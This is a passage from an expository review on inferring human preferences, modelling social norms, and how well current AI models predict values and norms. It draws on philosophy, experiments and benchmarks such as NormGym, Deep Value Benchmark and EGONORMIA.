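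Another assumption is that people who express regret mean it. If the woman says every afternoon that she shouldn't have had the cake, this assumption favours the view that she prefers salad but has trouble acting on that preference. Her words alone can't establish this, because speaking is behaviour too. Someone acting purely from habit could eat the cake at one o'clock and say she regrets it at three without having any preferences.

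Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* suggests that we also rely on emotions and on the stories people tell about themselves. He compares three situations in which something affects how much a buyer offers for a product:

- The buyer has just heard an irrelevant number. Almost everyone calls the effect a bias.
- The seller has just insulted or complimented the buyer. This seems partly reasonable.
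- The seller has done so in front of an audience. Armstrong considers the buyer's reaction perfectly rational.

The change in the offer could be the same each time. We judge it differently because we think people care about insults and reputation but not about random numbers. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about people who pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up where they started but with less money. Someone who does this might simply enjoy swapping, though economists treat it as proof of irrationality.

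Armstrong argues that if we asked people what they value and tried to filter out the lies and biases, we would need people to label which statements are lies in order to train the filter. They can lie or be biased about those labels too.

The forum post *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes the more general assumptions that people's goals are simple and that people are good at achieving them. It measures how good someone is at achieving a goal by how rarely a random way of acting would do better. This rules out the perverse planner, since a person who wanted salad would do better by tossing a coin than by always taking cake. But it counts just as heavily against the correct explanation of a woman who wants salad and gives in to temptation every day. The post acknowledges that people may turn out to be bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse, but considers this less likely.

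### Chosen, stated and endorsed preferences

"Preference" can mean three things. A chosen preference is what someone picks, a stated preference is what they say they want, and a reflectively endorsed preference is what they would stand by after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. The woman might choose cake and tell her colleagues that she would rather have salad. After a long talk with her doctor, she might decide that a slice a day does no harm and that she would rather stop feeling guilty about it.

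Choices, stated preferences and endorsed preferences are all imperfect guides to what a person values. Choices include slips and habits. Stated preferences may be dishonest and can depend on the question's wording, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes. Endorsed preferences seem the most authoritative, but they may depend on how the person reflects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people describe their values. Philosophers have proposed that people should adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two fit together, a state that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann object that such proposals are disputed and not defined precisely enough to use.

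The difference matters most when what someone wants depends on a mistaken belief. De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help this person smoke. A good predictor could forecast that the person will buy cigarettes, say they enjoy them and quit on learning the truth, but these forecasts don't determine which preference the system should serve.

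### Values that depend on someone's own concepts

So far, the observer and the woman have meant the same things by "cake" and "salad". The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in a forum post, *The Pointers Problem*, that we can't take this for granted. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are variables in a person's model of the world. To learn the person's values, an AI system would have to find out what, if anything, corresponds to those variables in its own model or in the world.

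Suppose a guest breaks the mug that a woman's father used and secretly replaces it with an identical one. She handles the new mug with the same care and is as content as before, but she has lost what she cared about, because she wanted to have her father's mug, not just to believe she had it. A system that judged by her contentment would count the swap as a success. In Wentworth's own example, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

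The problem is harder when a person's model of the world is wrong. Suppose someone cares whether ghosts are happy, but there are no ghosts. A system that adopts this person's model will predict the world badly, while one that keeps its own model will find nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost. A system could keep a separate record of what the person believes, as Fei and Zhao's does. That would help it predict that the person will leave food out for the ghosts, but it would not help it work out what would count as giving the person what they want.

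Wentworth doesn't think every concept is like this. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth and is useful for prediction, so even an alien would probably recognise it. Many of the things people value may be more like trees than ghosts.

This problem arises even for rational agents. Wentworth describes an agent that plans perfectly but whose choices don't reveal all its values, because it cares about things it can't affect. For example, a person may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, but never have an opportunity to do anything about it.

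### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks that we can often learn about values that people never get to act on. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this without anyone having seen the cousin run away from a scorpion, because the cousin presumably cares about staying healthy and a scorpion would threaten that.

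According to de Font-Reaulx, most values are connected in this way. People value some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to, so the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the value of any change it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. For example, suppose having flu is worth −10 to someone and not having it is worth 0. If they believe a vaccination would reduce their risk from 30% to 10%, their expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so the vaccination is worth 2 to them. If they believe they are already immune, it is worth nothing to them.

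This structure also lets an observer infer from someone's vaccination that they want to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can miss this, because it may record only that being vaccinated is rewarding. A plain ranking of outcomes has the same weakness, since it doesn't show that the person wants one thing for the sake of another.

This convincingly answers the worry that human values are too numerous and varied to learn one at a time. It explains how a system could predict people's attitudes to a new technology or an unprecedented disaster without past behaviour to copy. But it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it assumes that people are roughly rational in how they connect means and ends. The formula also works just as well with the sign of every value reversed. Someone who loved flu would value the vaccination at −2, and a perverse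 planner with that value would get vaccinated.

### What a tidy room reveals

We can find evidence of what people value without watching them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If the robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, it can infer that the people there have deliberately avoided the vase.

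Suppose the vase stands on one of two equally short routes to the door. Somebody who doesn't care about it takes each route half the time and breaks the vase on the first trip along the wrong one. The chance that it survives five trips is 1/2 to the fifth power, or about 3%. Somebody who cares about the vase never breaks it. If both kinds of person were equally likely to begin with, an intact vase after five trips raises the probability that the person cares to about 97%. (These numbers are invented.)

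Shah and colleagues' program does this with many possible pasts. It considers various reward functions, simulates how a noisily rational person called Alice might have acted under each, and finds the one that makes the present state of the room most likely. They tested it in small simulated worlds:

- A robot that had instructions only to reach a door avoided a vase on the way.
- A robot with no instructions saw apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more.
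- A robot found a toy train running and one of its two batteries gone. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it used the other battery. Two rival methods that penalise side effects failed when the robot's instructions didn't mention the train.

The program failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, because the intact vase was then no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers stopped telling the program where Alice had started, it considered more possible routes, including some that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

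Some preferences leave no such evidence. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there. A later paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), extends the method to more complex simulated robots. It gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be.

The method is still useful to a household robot. If the robot found the pieces of a broken mug in a drawer, it could infer that somebody wanted to keep them. But the method assumes that Alice is noisily rational. If she wanted to smash the vase but consistently acted against her own wishes, the room would look exactly the same.

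### What a perfect predictor would still lack

A perfect predictor could forecast everything the woman in the canteen would do and say in any situation, including how she would answer every question and what she would conclude after years of reflection. Those forecasts still wouldn't show which of her actions express her values and which are habits, mistakes or politeness. More observations wouldn't help, because the predictor could already forecast them.

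It might do better if it could see how she makes her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, also called Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his confident manner that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, so somebody who could inspect it might be able to tell what she wants. Laplace's demon could inspect it, since its description of the world includes Alice's brain, but it would first have to know which patterns in her brain stand for cards, for Bob and for winning.

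If a complete model is one that predicts everything people do, the argument for values in world models therefore establishes only that such a model must contain whatever makes the woman take the cake and later say she regrets it. The model doesn't have to separate what she wants from how she chooses, because a model that separates the two wrongly, or not at all, can make exactly the same predictions as one that separates them correctly.

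## How a model of values and norms differs from a model of physics

The woman in the canteen could physically walk straight to the counter for her cake, but the people in the queue would object. A model of the canteen therefore has to separate what she can do from what others will accept. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) builds this separation into a simulated world for testing AI agents. Besides a transition function, this world has a function that gives 1 if an agent's move is permissible under the community's norm and 0 if it isn't. A forbidden move works as well as a permitted one, but the agent receives a public mark of disapproval.

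### What counts as evidence

Unlike a law of physics, a norm can still hold when someone breaks it. If someone drops a mug and it floats, either something is holding it up, such as a thread, or the law that predicted its fall is wrong. If a man walks past twelve people to the front of a queue, he refutes the forecast that everyone will queue, but not the norm of queueing. If the people behind him mutter and the cashier sends him back, these reactions confirm the norm. If nobody minded, that would be evidence against it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) says that a behaviour stops being inappropriate if people stop treating it that way.

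Breaches can also be more informative than compliance. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the canteen has a norm of queueing and that people there merely have a habit of it. If 99% of people would queue in either case, watching a hundred of them stand in line doesn't help. Then somebody jumps the queue. If the chance of a complaint is 0.9 with a norm and 0.05 with a mere habit, a complaint raises the probability of a norm to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. (These numbers are invented.)

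How people react to an act may depend on why someone did it, even if the result is the same. Leibo and colleagues describe a study of the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. The researchers told participants stories about a warrior who had failed to contribute to the fighting, and asked whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse to let their daughter marry him. Participants endorsed these sanctions more often if the warrior was a coward than if he was unskilled. A model that recorded only how much each man contributed would miss this difference.

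### Why people queue

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm through people's expectations of each other. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- They believe that enough other people follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- They believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it. This is a normative expectation, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe as a second-order belief because it is a belief about what others believe.

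The conditions distinguish norms from other regular behaviour. A woman who carries an umbrella in the rain would carry it whatever other people did. She drives on the left because other drivers do, and would even if none of them cared. But she may wait her turn at the counter only because she believes both that others will wait and that they think she should.

A norm can therefore survive while nobody follows it. Suppose the canteen is about to close and people start pushing forward. The woman pushes too, because she no longer believes that the others will wait, but she would still rather queue if they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* explains that people's behaviour matches their normative beliefs only when they have this conditional preference and believe that others will conform. A forecaster who looked only at the pushing might conclude that the norm had gone,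 and would then fail to predict the next day's orderly queue. The physics of falling involves no such expectations, because a mug falls the same way whatever other mugs do.

### When people split 60 to 40

Suppose a man near the front of a canteen queue lets a friend join him. Of 100 people who use the canteen, 60 call this unacceptable and 40 think it is fine. A model that gives a single verdict can match at most 60% of their answers, so it is better to predict the distribution of answers.

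We can score a forecast of this kind by its log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a person's actual answer. Lower is better. If the model gives "unacceptable" a probability of q, its average loss over the 100 people is

−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

If 60% of people give one answer to a question and 40% give the other, a model's average log loss is lowest when it gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6. The loss is then about 0.673 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. A model that gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.9 scores 0.984, which is worse, even though it favours the more common answer.

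The best possible score improves if the model has more information about each person. Suppose half of the 100 people work in an office where 90% object to the friend, and the other half work in one where 30% do. The overall split is still 60 to 40, but a model that is given each person's office can reach an average loss of about 0.468.

Physical forecasts have a limit of this kind too. If a mug has a 0.7 chance of breaking and nobody can find out more about it, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.611. But after the mug falls, everyone can see whether it broke. After the friend joins the queue, the 100 people may agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was acceptable, and further answers would only measure that split more precisely.

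In the talk *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo (2025) describes a society as a stable group whose members may really disagree. Institutions and shared ideas of appropriate behaviour stop their conflicts from breaking the group up. He rejects the idea that a common standard lies behind the disagreement and that a good enough model could recover it.

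The blogger andreiski, in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, objects that a distribution of opinions leaves out people's reasons. A therapist doesn't help a client decide whether to leave a partner by replying only that leaving and staying are both options. Reasons also matter for prediction. If the 60 people object because the friend will delay them, most of them should mind less when the friend only wants a napkin. If they object because pushing in is disrespectful, they may mind just as much. The distribution is the right target for any one case, but a model that has only memorised distributions will have trouble when the case changes.

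### From one community to another

Some physical quantities vary from place to place, such as friction on carpet and on tiles, but a robot can measure friction by pushing something across the floor. It can't tell whether a smile at a stranger is friendly or rude by examining the smile, because its meaning differs between societies. Some rules apply only within a single family, such as washing hands after coming in from outside, which was a rule in one author's childhood home.

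Much of this variation is arbitrary, in that a community could have settled on a different rule, but the rules can still matter to the people who hold them. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. They also cite a study of over 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. People in most places preferred to save more lives and to save the young over the old, but how strongly they held these preferences varied between cultures. People from different places might therefore disagree about whether to save one young person or three older ones.

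Outsiders may not notice when people correct them. The anthropologist Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly.

Norms also change over time, sometimes quickly, so data about them can go out of date in a way that measurements of falling mugs don't. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a minority tried to replace a group's convention with its own. Once the minority grew beyond about 25% of the group, everyone adopted its convention. If such a shift has happened since the period a model's data covers, more data from that period won't correct the model.

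### Learning the rules on arrival

Norms vary so much that no list of them will ever be complete. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that AI agents need normative competence instead. This is the ability to notice social sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them and adjust future behaviour.

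The essay explains norms through "classification institutions", which determine what counts as punishable in a group. Such an institution may be a court or a legislature. In small foraging societies it is group discussion, and in a canteen it may be just a shared pattern of reactions. A competent agent has to predict both how the relevant institution will classify an action and whether anyone will punish it. For example, parking on a double yellow line at three in the morning is clearly a violation, but the chance of a fine may be tiny.

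Hadfield and her co-authors imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The agent has instructions about price, quality and reliability. It then learns that a long-standing supplier may not have paid its taxes, either from accusations on social media or from a lower court's guilty verdict. No set of instructions can anticipate every such case, so the agent has to predict what courts, officials and ordinary people will accept.

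Li and colleagues tested this ability by placing AI agents in simulated cafés, shops and post offices. Each community had one of 50 invented norms, such as a zigzag queue at the counter or a ban on a particular exit, so the agents couldn't rely on norms they had read about in training. A newcomer had 200 steps to watch the others, move around and see who got a red cross for a violation. It then had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm, not following it. A planning program with no information about the norm completed every task and broke the norm every time. (The researchers had chosen tasks in which the shortest route was always a violation.)

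The language models learned mainly from their own violations. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents ignore this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but revised its belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

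Common behaviour can also be mistaken for an enforced rule. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer among AI agents that would share their reasoning about difficult questions only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Some of the other agents also had habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer, a small language model with a second model to edit its messages, often copied these habits along with the rule. The researchers then limited its messages to 200 words and gave the other agents wordier habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but almost all the AI systems kept copying and got worse at both answering the questions and following the rule.

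Both experiments used artificial communities with clear signals. In real communities, people may show disapproval only by staying silent, and several norms may apply at once.

### Habit or fear of punishment

The theory behind Hadfield's essay assumes that people act rationally and avoid behaviour that they expect others to punish. In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues argue that people usually act more like a language model completing a text. They recognise the kind of situation they are in and do what someone like them does there. In this theory, a behaviour is a norm if strangers in a society conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite. "Conventionally" means that people keep approving and disapproving of the same things because of precedent. If we could replace someone's memories of orderly queues with memories of people pushing, that person would be more likely to push.

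Leibo and colleagues want to explain five facts about norms with this theory: they depend on context, are largely arbitrary, usually guide people automatically, can change quickly, and rely on social approval and disapproval. Automatic guidance is important because people keep to familiar norms even when distraction or hurry leaves them little capacity to weigh consequences.

The two theories seem to predict different behaviour when nobody is watching. In an example that Leibo and colleagues take from the philosopher Peter Railton, Martha helps herself to food from her friend Kim's fridge but doesn't read Kim's diary, though she would like to and would probably get away with it. Habit explains this well, but fear of punishment doesn't. A defender of the rational theory can say that Martha also dislikes breaking norms. Leibo and colleagues object to theories of this kind because the modeller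 has to put people's preferences in by hand. But their own theory has a similar weakness. Almost any behaviour continues some pattern, so the theory makes a definite prediction only if we know which pattern a person will follow.

Hadfield's essay also considers more than punishment. It compares normative competence to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who judges whether an action deserves blame, even if nobody would blame the person. Martha may be imagining such an observer when she leaves the diary alone.

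### Forecasts that change the norm

If people follow a norm partly because they expect others to, a published forecast can change whether they follow it. Suppose 100 people use a canteen. Ten always queue, ten never do, and the other 80 queue if they expect at least half of the people there to queue. A notice on the door gives a forecast of how many will queue, and everyone believes it.

| Published forecast | People who then queue | Was the forecast right? |
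|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | Yes |
| 60 | 90 | No |
| 40 | 10 | No |
| 10 | 10 | Yes |

The forecasts of 90 and 10 are both perfectly accurate, because posting either one makes it come true. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even if almost everybody in the canteen would rather have a queue. If the lower forecast stayed up long enough, people might also stop thinking that others ought to queue, and the norm would disappear.

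Public decisions can affect attitudes in a similar way. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so researchers could compare them. According to Leibo and colleagues, the comparison supported the conclusion that legalisation itself changed people's attitudes. Legalisation is a public signal of what a community accepts, though it isn't a forecast.

A physical forecast can also change events, since someone who hears that a mug is about to fall may catch it, but the forecast doesn't change the law of gravity.

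### Conditions and objectives

Norms and values also differ from each other in form. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, model norms as conditions to be fulfilled and values as objectives to be pursued. An action either meets a condition or doesn't, whereas it can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree. If v(s,a) measures how well action a serves a value in state s, an agent should

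choose the a that maximises v(s,a), subject to a being acceptable in s.

Suppose the woman in the canteen wants to get her lunch as quickly as possible. She can jump the queue and wait 2 minutes, order through an app and wait 5, or queue and wait 8. If only time mattered, she would jump the queue. The norm rules that out, so she uses the app.

A programmer could turn the norm into an objective by adding a 4-minute penalty for jumping the queue. Jumping then counts as 6 minutes, and she still uses the app. But if the app breaks down, she jumps the queue, because 6 minutes is less than the 8 minutes for queueing. If the norm were a strict condition, she would queue. A larger penalty would fix this case, but with any finite penalty, a long enough delay would still make jumping worthwhile.

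Real norms are not always so strict. Most people would let somebody with a badly cut hand go to the front. Norms can also conflict and leave no acceptable action. Sileno and Zurek then use values to decide which norm should give way. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a self-driving car with an ambulance behind it. To let the ambulance pass, the car would have to cross a solid line, which traffic rules normally forbid. In their model, the legal situation is a hidden part of the context that determines which outcomes the car prefers, so the car can normally prefer to stay in its lane but prefer to cross the line for an ambulance.

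*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* distinguishes constraints that a system must always respect, such as keeping a bank balance positive, from targets that it can reach and set aside, such as charging a battery to 80%. Many human values fit neither category. For example, a person never finishes being a good friend, and no single level of friendship counts as enough.

### Differences of kind and of degree

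A falling mug is easy to predict with physics. Weather forecasters and economists predict more complicated systems, and they already deal with some of the problems that arise in modeling values and norms.

| Feature of norms and values | Weather forecasting | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| A breach can confirm the rule | No | Only where people follow norms, such as repaying debts |
| People disagree even when they know the facts | No, because it either rains or it doesn't | Yes, because people's tastes differ |
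| Patterns vary by place and time | Yes, because climates differ and change | Yes, because tastes and institutions change |
| Publishing a forecast can change the outcome | Hardly, because a forecast can empty a beach but not stop the rain | Yes, because predicting a bank's collapse can start a run on it |
| Conditions limit the pursuit of objectives | No | Yes, because budgets and laws restrict what people can buy |

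Local variation makes a model of norms different from a model of physics only in degree, because both can use local data. Meteorologists apply the same equations everywhere and put in local measurements, whereas nobody has equations that predict a community's table manners from its circumstances.

Disagreement and feedback distinguish models of people from models of physical systems such as storms, but they aren't specific to norms. Economists who model prices already predict distributions of choices and consider how people will respond to an announcement. The difference between conditions and objectives depends partly on how we represent them. Sileno and Zurek point out that each can be rewritten as the other, though the rewritten version may lose information or be less useful in practice.

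The difference in evidence is the best candidate for a difference of kind, though it is less sharp than the floating mug example suggests. Even in mathematics, people don't always give up a rule when they find a counterexample. Andreiski describes the history of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians kept the formula and made its assumptions more precise to exclude solids with holes.

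When a man jumps a queue, people think he did something wrong, and they still accept the rule he broke. If a picture frame falls when they expected it to stay up, they conclude that their expectation was mistaken. A model of norms therefore has to represent how people should behave separately from how they do behave, while a model of physics only has to represent how objects behave.

Norms can still be tested in the ordinary way, because the claim that people in this canteen have a norm of queueing describes those people. A norm can also fit into an ordinary world model. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the norm is a hidden part of the state, which also includes walls and chairs that every agent can see.

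## What current AI models can predict about human values

The fourth step in the argument for adding values and norms to world models is that models trained on physical data or on text don't represent them adequately. Whether this is true depends on what a model has to predict. Any large language model can predict that people will disapprove of a thief, but it may not be able to predict how a particular woman will feel about a particular mug.

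### Everyday moral judgements

A base model is a language model trained to predict text, with no further training as an assistant. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested how much ordinary morality such models learn from text alone. They used four open models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

Base models often answer questions badly even when they have the relevant knowledge. One way to draw out that knowledge is to have the model label a long list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", as true or false, without ever giving it a right answer.

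1. A program gives random labels to a few of the claims.
2. It labels another claim or changes an earlier label, and removes any contradictions, such as saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.
3. It calculates how probable the model finds each label, given all the others. If the total has gone up, it keeps the change. (It occasionally keeps a change for the worse, to avoid getting stuck.)
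4. It repeats the last two steps many times.

The method works because labels that follow a single concept, such as what people consider rude, help predict one another, while random labels don't.

The researchers compared the results with people's judgements of 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. All four models matched people at least 81% of the time. Without this method, the smaller Llama did only slightly better than chance. On everyday cases from ETHICS, another collection, the method raised Mistral 7B's score from 67% to 96%.

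The models did worst on questions about which of two events is more pleasant. In one example, someone plays hide and seek with a little brother, who either giggles whenever he gets caught or gets tired enough to take a nap without whining. Mistral 7B's score on such questions rose only from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but a simpler explanation may be that the two events are about equally pleasant, as they seem to be in this example.

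These scores mostly concern clear cases, because ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its American, Canadian and British annotators disagreed. Thick concepts such as "cruel" are hard to apply in borderline cases. ETHICS had also been public since 2020, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers. Still, the models had learned a good deal about what people approve of without anyone deliberately training them on moral labels.

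A further test combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people into statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models rejected about 12% of the statements, assistants about 10%, and the new method 4%. All rejected fewer when the statement said that people "should have" the right. The test counts a rejection as a sign of bias, but someone who denies that poor people have the right to own property may be describing a country where they don't. Only the version with "should" clearly requires a value judgement.

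### One person's values

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models could predict individual people's survey answers. They turned 93,279 people's answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 statements that a person had agreed with, then tried to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions. In a version that grouped the answers into broad positions, the best models of the time scored between 55% and 65%.

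| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with age, income and other demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other respondents' answers | 74.7% |

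GPT-4o was given 200 statements about a person and predicted that person's answers slightly less accurately than a method that ignores the person and gives the most common answer. A small model trained on survey answers did 11 points better than GPT-4o, but only one point better than a method that looks up similar respondents without using the meaning of their answers. GPT-4o therefore seems to have lacked information about which answers go together, and the survey data supplied it.

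We shouldn't expect any method to reach 100%, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews work on digital twins, models that are given one person's answers and then predict that person's answers to new questions. Twins of 2,058 Americans, built from a 500-question survey about personality, reasoning, money and shopping, gave the right answer about 72% of the time. That is 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers when they retook the test, which implies that they matched them about 82% of the time. Most of the gap between 72% and 100% therefore comes from people's inconsistency. These results can't be compared directly with those of the 2024 models, because many of the twins' questions weren't about values.

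*Synthetic Personalities* also cites evidence that the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes it worse at matching human behaviour. Telling an assistant to play a certain kind of person didn't improve its predictions about individuals. One possible reason is that developers train assistants to be polite, fair and patient, and these habits affect their predictions about people who are not. If so, a system's own values can make it worse at predicting other people's.

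### How many respondents is a model worth?

Some pollsters now use language models to simulate respondents and predict the views of a whole population. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how many real interviews such a model can replace.

If a share θ_k of the population would choose option k, the variance of one random person's answer is

V = Σ θ_k(1 − θ_k),

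and the expected squared error of a poll of n people is V/n. A model with an average squared error of G is therefore as accurate as a poll of r = V/G people. In the canteen where people split 60 to 40 over the friend in the queue, V = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a model predicts 70% and 30%, its squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and 0.48/0.02 = 24. A model that is usually wrong by about ten percentage points on such questions is worth 24 respondents.

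Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The small open models were worth 6 to 8 respondents each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was worth 21, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23. For comparison, using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10.

Some of the models' success on these older surveys may come from memory. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American study, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. The researchers therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after all the models had finished training. On these questions, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. These scores were higher than those on the older surveys because most of the new polls came from the United States and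 Western Europe, where every model does better. On surveys of Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

Asking more models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, the sixteen models together were as informative as 25 respondents, but would have been as informative as 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so two models that agree about what Kenyans think may both be wrong.

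The models were much better at predicting how a group, such as young people or conservatives, differs from everyone else. The best model alone predicted a group's result as accurately as a poll of 27 of its members. Using the whole population's result as the prediction was as accurate as a poll of 15. With the population's result in its prompt, the model was as accurate as a poll of 163. So the model could apparently predict a lot about how conservatives differ from other Americans, but less about where Americans as a whole stood.

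Current AI models can predict what people think, but imprecisely, and some of their errors have little to do with understanding values. For example, nobody can deduce this month's opinion of a politician from last year's text. On questions that a weekly poll repeated within five weeks, the previous result alone was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, and far more informative than the predictions of any model that lacked it.

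### Values and surface features

Different values can explain the same choices until circumstances change. For example, a patient may always pick doctors who take time to explain the options, and those doctors may all be family doctors. If the patient then had to choose between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't, the choice would show which trait matters to them.

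The test in *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model up to 40 choices that one user made between AI assistants. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swap the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

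The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, predicted the choice that fitted the deeper value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did no better with 40 examples than with a handful, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate to 25%, perhaps because the models kept mentioning the surface features as they reasoned. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

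The 30% measures which explanation the models prefer when the user's past choices fit both equally well, so it isn't an error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable. Someone choosing software may care more about its style than its principles. The 33% is harder to defend, because by then the models had been told which explanation to use.

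The models did well when the researchers told them which value each option expressed, so their difficulty seems to be working out a value from a series of choices. People who knew the user's value predicted the choice 91% of the time, but their task was easier, so that figure doesn't show how people would do on the main test. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result may not hold for current ones. But performance didn't improve with model size, which suggests that a bigger model wouldn't automatically do better.

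### Norms on video

In a written story, the author has already picked out most of what matters. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead used first-person video to test vision-language models, language models that also take in images. In one clip, a hiking partner gets stuck in the mud. The model has to choose what the person with the camera should do next from five options, and then choose the best justification. The right answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there.

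The test has 1,853 questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would score about 25%.

To find the causes of errors, the researchers read the models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks. Fewer than 25% of the errors came from misperceiving the scene, and more than 70% came from faulty reasoning about norms. In some of these, the model chose an action that made no sense in the situation, and in others it recognised the relevant norms but prioritised the wrong one. Mistakes about priority made up a larger share of the errors for better models, and the largest share for people. This could mean that priorities are the hardest part of the task, or that some of the official answers are debatable.

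Later scores are higher but hard to compare with earlier ones. *Act2See* (2026) reports 64.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a verified subset of the questions. The same model had scored 47.2% on the original test, so much of the rise probably comes from a change in the questions or the set-up. *Act2See* also reports 48.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, above GPT-4o's 45.5%.

In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the official answers, and the reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In one scene with a lawnmower, the official answer was about cleaning up later and did not address the danger from the mower, so a model that put safety first would have lost a point.

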